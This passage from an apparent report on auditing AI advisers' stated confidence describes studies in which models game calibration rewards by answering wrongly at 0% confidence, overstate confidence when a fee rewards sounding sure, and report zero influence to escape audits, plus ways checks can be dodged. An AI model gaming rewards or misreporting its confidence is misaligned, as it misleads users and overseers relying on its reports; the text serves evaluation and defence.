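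A proper score can still encourage deliberately wrong answers if it is weighted too heavily relative to correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point out that a model can get a perfect confidence score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus twice the squared error of the stated confidence. On a question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores zero. If the squared error has weight k, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the chance of success is below 1 − 1/k, which cannot happen if k is at most 1. Tan and colleagues found that models did learn such tricks on realistic sets of questions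 when the reward allowed it.

A model rewarded for accurate confidence can still gain by misstating it if the model is also rewarded for approval, just as a forecaster scored for accuracy can still gain by misleading a client if a commission is at stake. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose reward combines a proper score with a bonus when a person approves their actions. It proves that, for a broad class of models, training would push the model away from honest reports even if it started with them. A developer who says that a model was "trained for calibration" should therefore also say what else the training rewarded.

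### How people respond to stated confidence

How users respond to stated confidence also matters. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, argue that designers should use displayed uncertainty to influence when people rely on a model. In a pilot study with 180 participants, their design led people to check the model's output more often and sharply reduced how often they accepted wrong answers without checking. Because the study fixed the rule for displaying uncertainty, it tested how people respond to the display, but not whether a model with a stake would report its uncertainty honestly.

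The best-calibrated display isn't always the best one for teaching people. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the classifier's verdicts.

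Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration score falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (lower is better). These people mainly learned to be less extreme, and they didn't clearly improve more than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart. The result concerns what people learn for later use without the AI. It doesn't suggest that they would make better decisions by taking miscalibrated forecasts at face value, but it does mean that a gap between an adviser's confidence and its accuracy can have an innocent purpose.

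Pooling forecasts can also help the user. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes merging an AI's forecasts into a few categories, with boundaries chosen to offset biases in how people use the forecasts. The resulting record could look much like that of an adviser that pools forecasts for its own gain, so an evaluator needs to know who chose the categories and why.

### What an evaluator should ask for

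An evaluator should first identify the adviser's incentives. The developer should disclose what the training rewarded, how the operator earns money, and any hidden instructions about engagement or sales. The evaluator also needs to know which decisions depend on the stated confidence. For example, if software lets an agent act without permission when its stated confidence reaches 90%, the evaluator should look closely at any cluster of forecasts just above 90%.

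The person judging the adviser should then ask for the full spread of its forecasts, with the number of cases and the success rate at each forecast level. He should also ask for its Brier score alongside the score of a constant forecast, as in the table of training results.

He should also ask for results within groups, such as subjects, difficulty levels or types of user. He should choose the groups himself and keep some private, so that a sender can't pool cases within each group.

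The most valuable check is to ask the model for its confidence on the same cases with and without a stake. This is hardly possible with a human adviser, who would remember the case and know that her commission was gone. An AI model can start afresh each time. Here is what the check would show for four advisers on the asset that pays 80% or 20% of the time:

| Adviser | Forecasts without a stake | Forecasts with a stake | Calibration error with a stake | Brier score without / with |
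|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and well informed | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Honest but less informed | 60% or 20% | 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Overclaims | 80% or 20% | Always 80% | 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Pools | 80% or 20% | 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 / 0.22 |

Only the forecasts made without a stake separate the adviser who pools from the honest one who knows less.

The evaluator can also group the forecasts made with a stake according to the forecasts made without one. In the mathematics experiment, Arghal and colleagues selected the answers for which the model had stated less than 60% confidence outside the game. In the game, the model stated at least 60% confidence for 65% of those answers.

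The type of stake matters in this comparison. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but that penalty didn't reward the models for sounding confident, as the fee in the delegation game did. An evaluator who tests only with penalties for errors could therefore miss bluffing. He should test with the stake the model will have in use, and try several wordings of the prompt, because the bluffing rate in the delegation game varied so much with the prompt.

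Changing the prompt can't remove a stake that training built in. If a model learned to sound confident because users liked it, it may exaggerate its confidence equally under both prompts. The evaluator should therefore also compare its forecasts with those of an independent model trained to judge its answers. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, such a model did nearly as well on familiar questions as the one trained with the Brier reward, but worse on new ones.

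Finally, the evaluator should check a random sample of cases, regardless of the model's stated confidence. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong if the checks aren't random. The researchers asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, and scored the reports by changing one part at a time.

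If the auditor mostly checks the parts that a model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by calling nothing important. A truthful report still loses points by chance. If a part changes the answer half the time, three trials give an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.08. The model can avoid this penalty by reporting zero. When the prompt explained how reports would be scored, five commercial models switched almost completely between honest reports and silence as the audit rule changed. Zhang and colleagues prove that setting aside part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report makes honesty better than silence.

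The same problem can arise with an AI adviser's stated confidence. If the evaluator checked only forecasts above 90%, a model could avoid the check by giving 89%. If he learned the outcome only when a user followed the advice, he would never see how good options turned out when users rejected them because the model had understated their chances.
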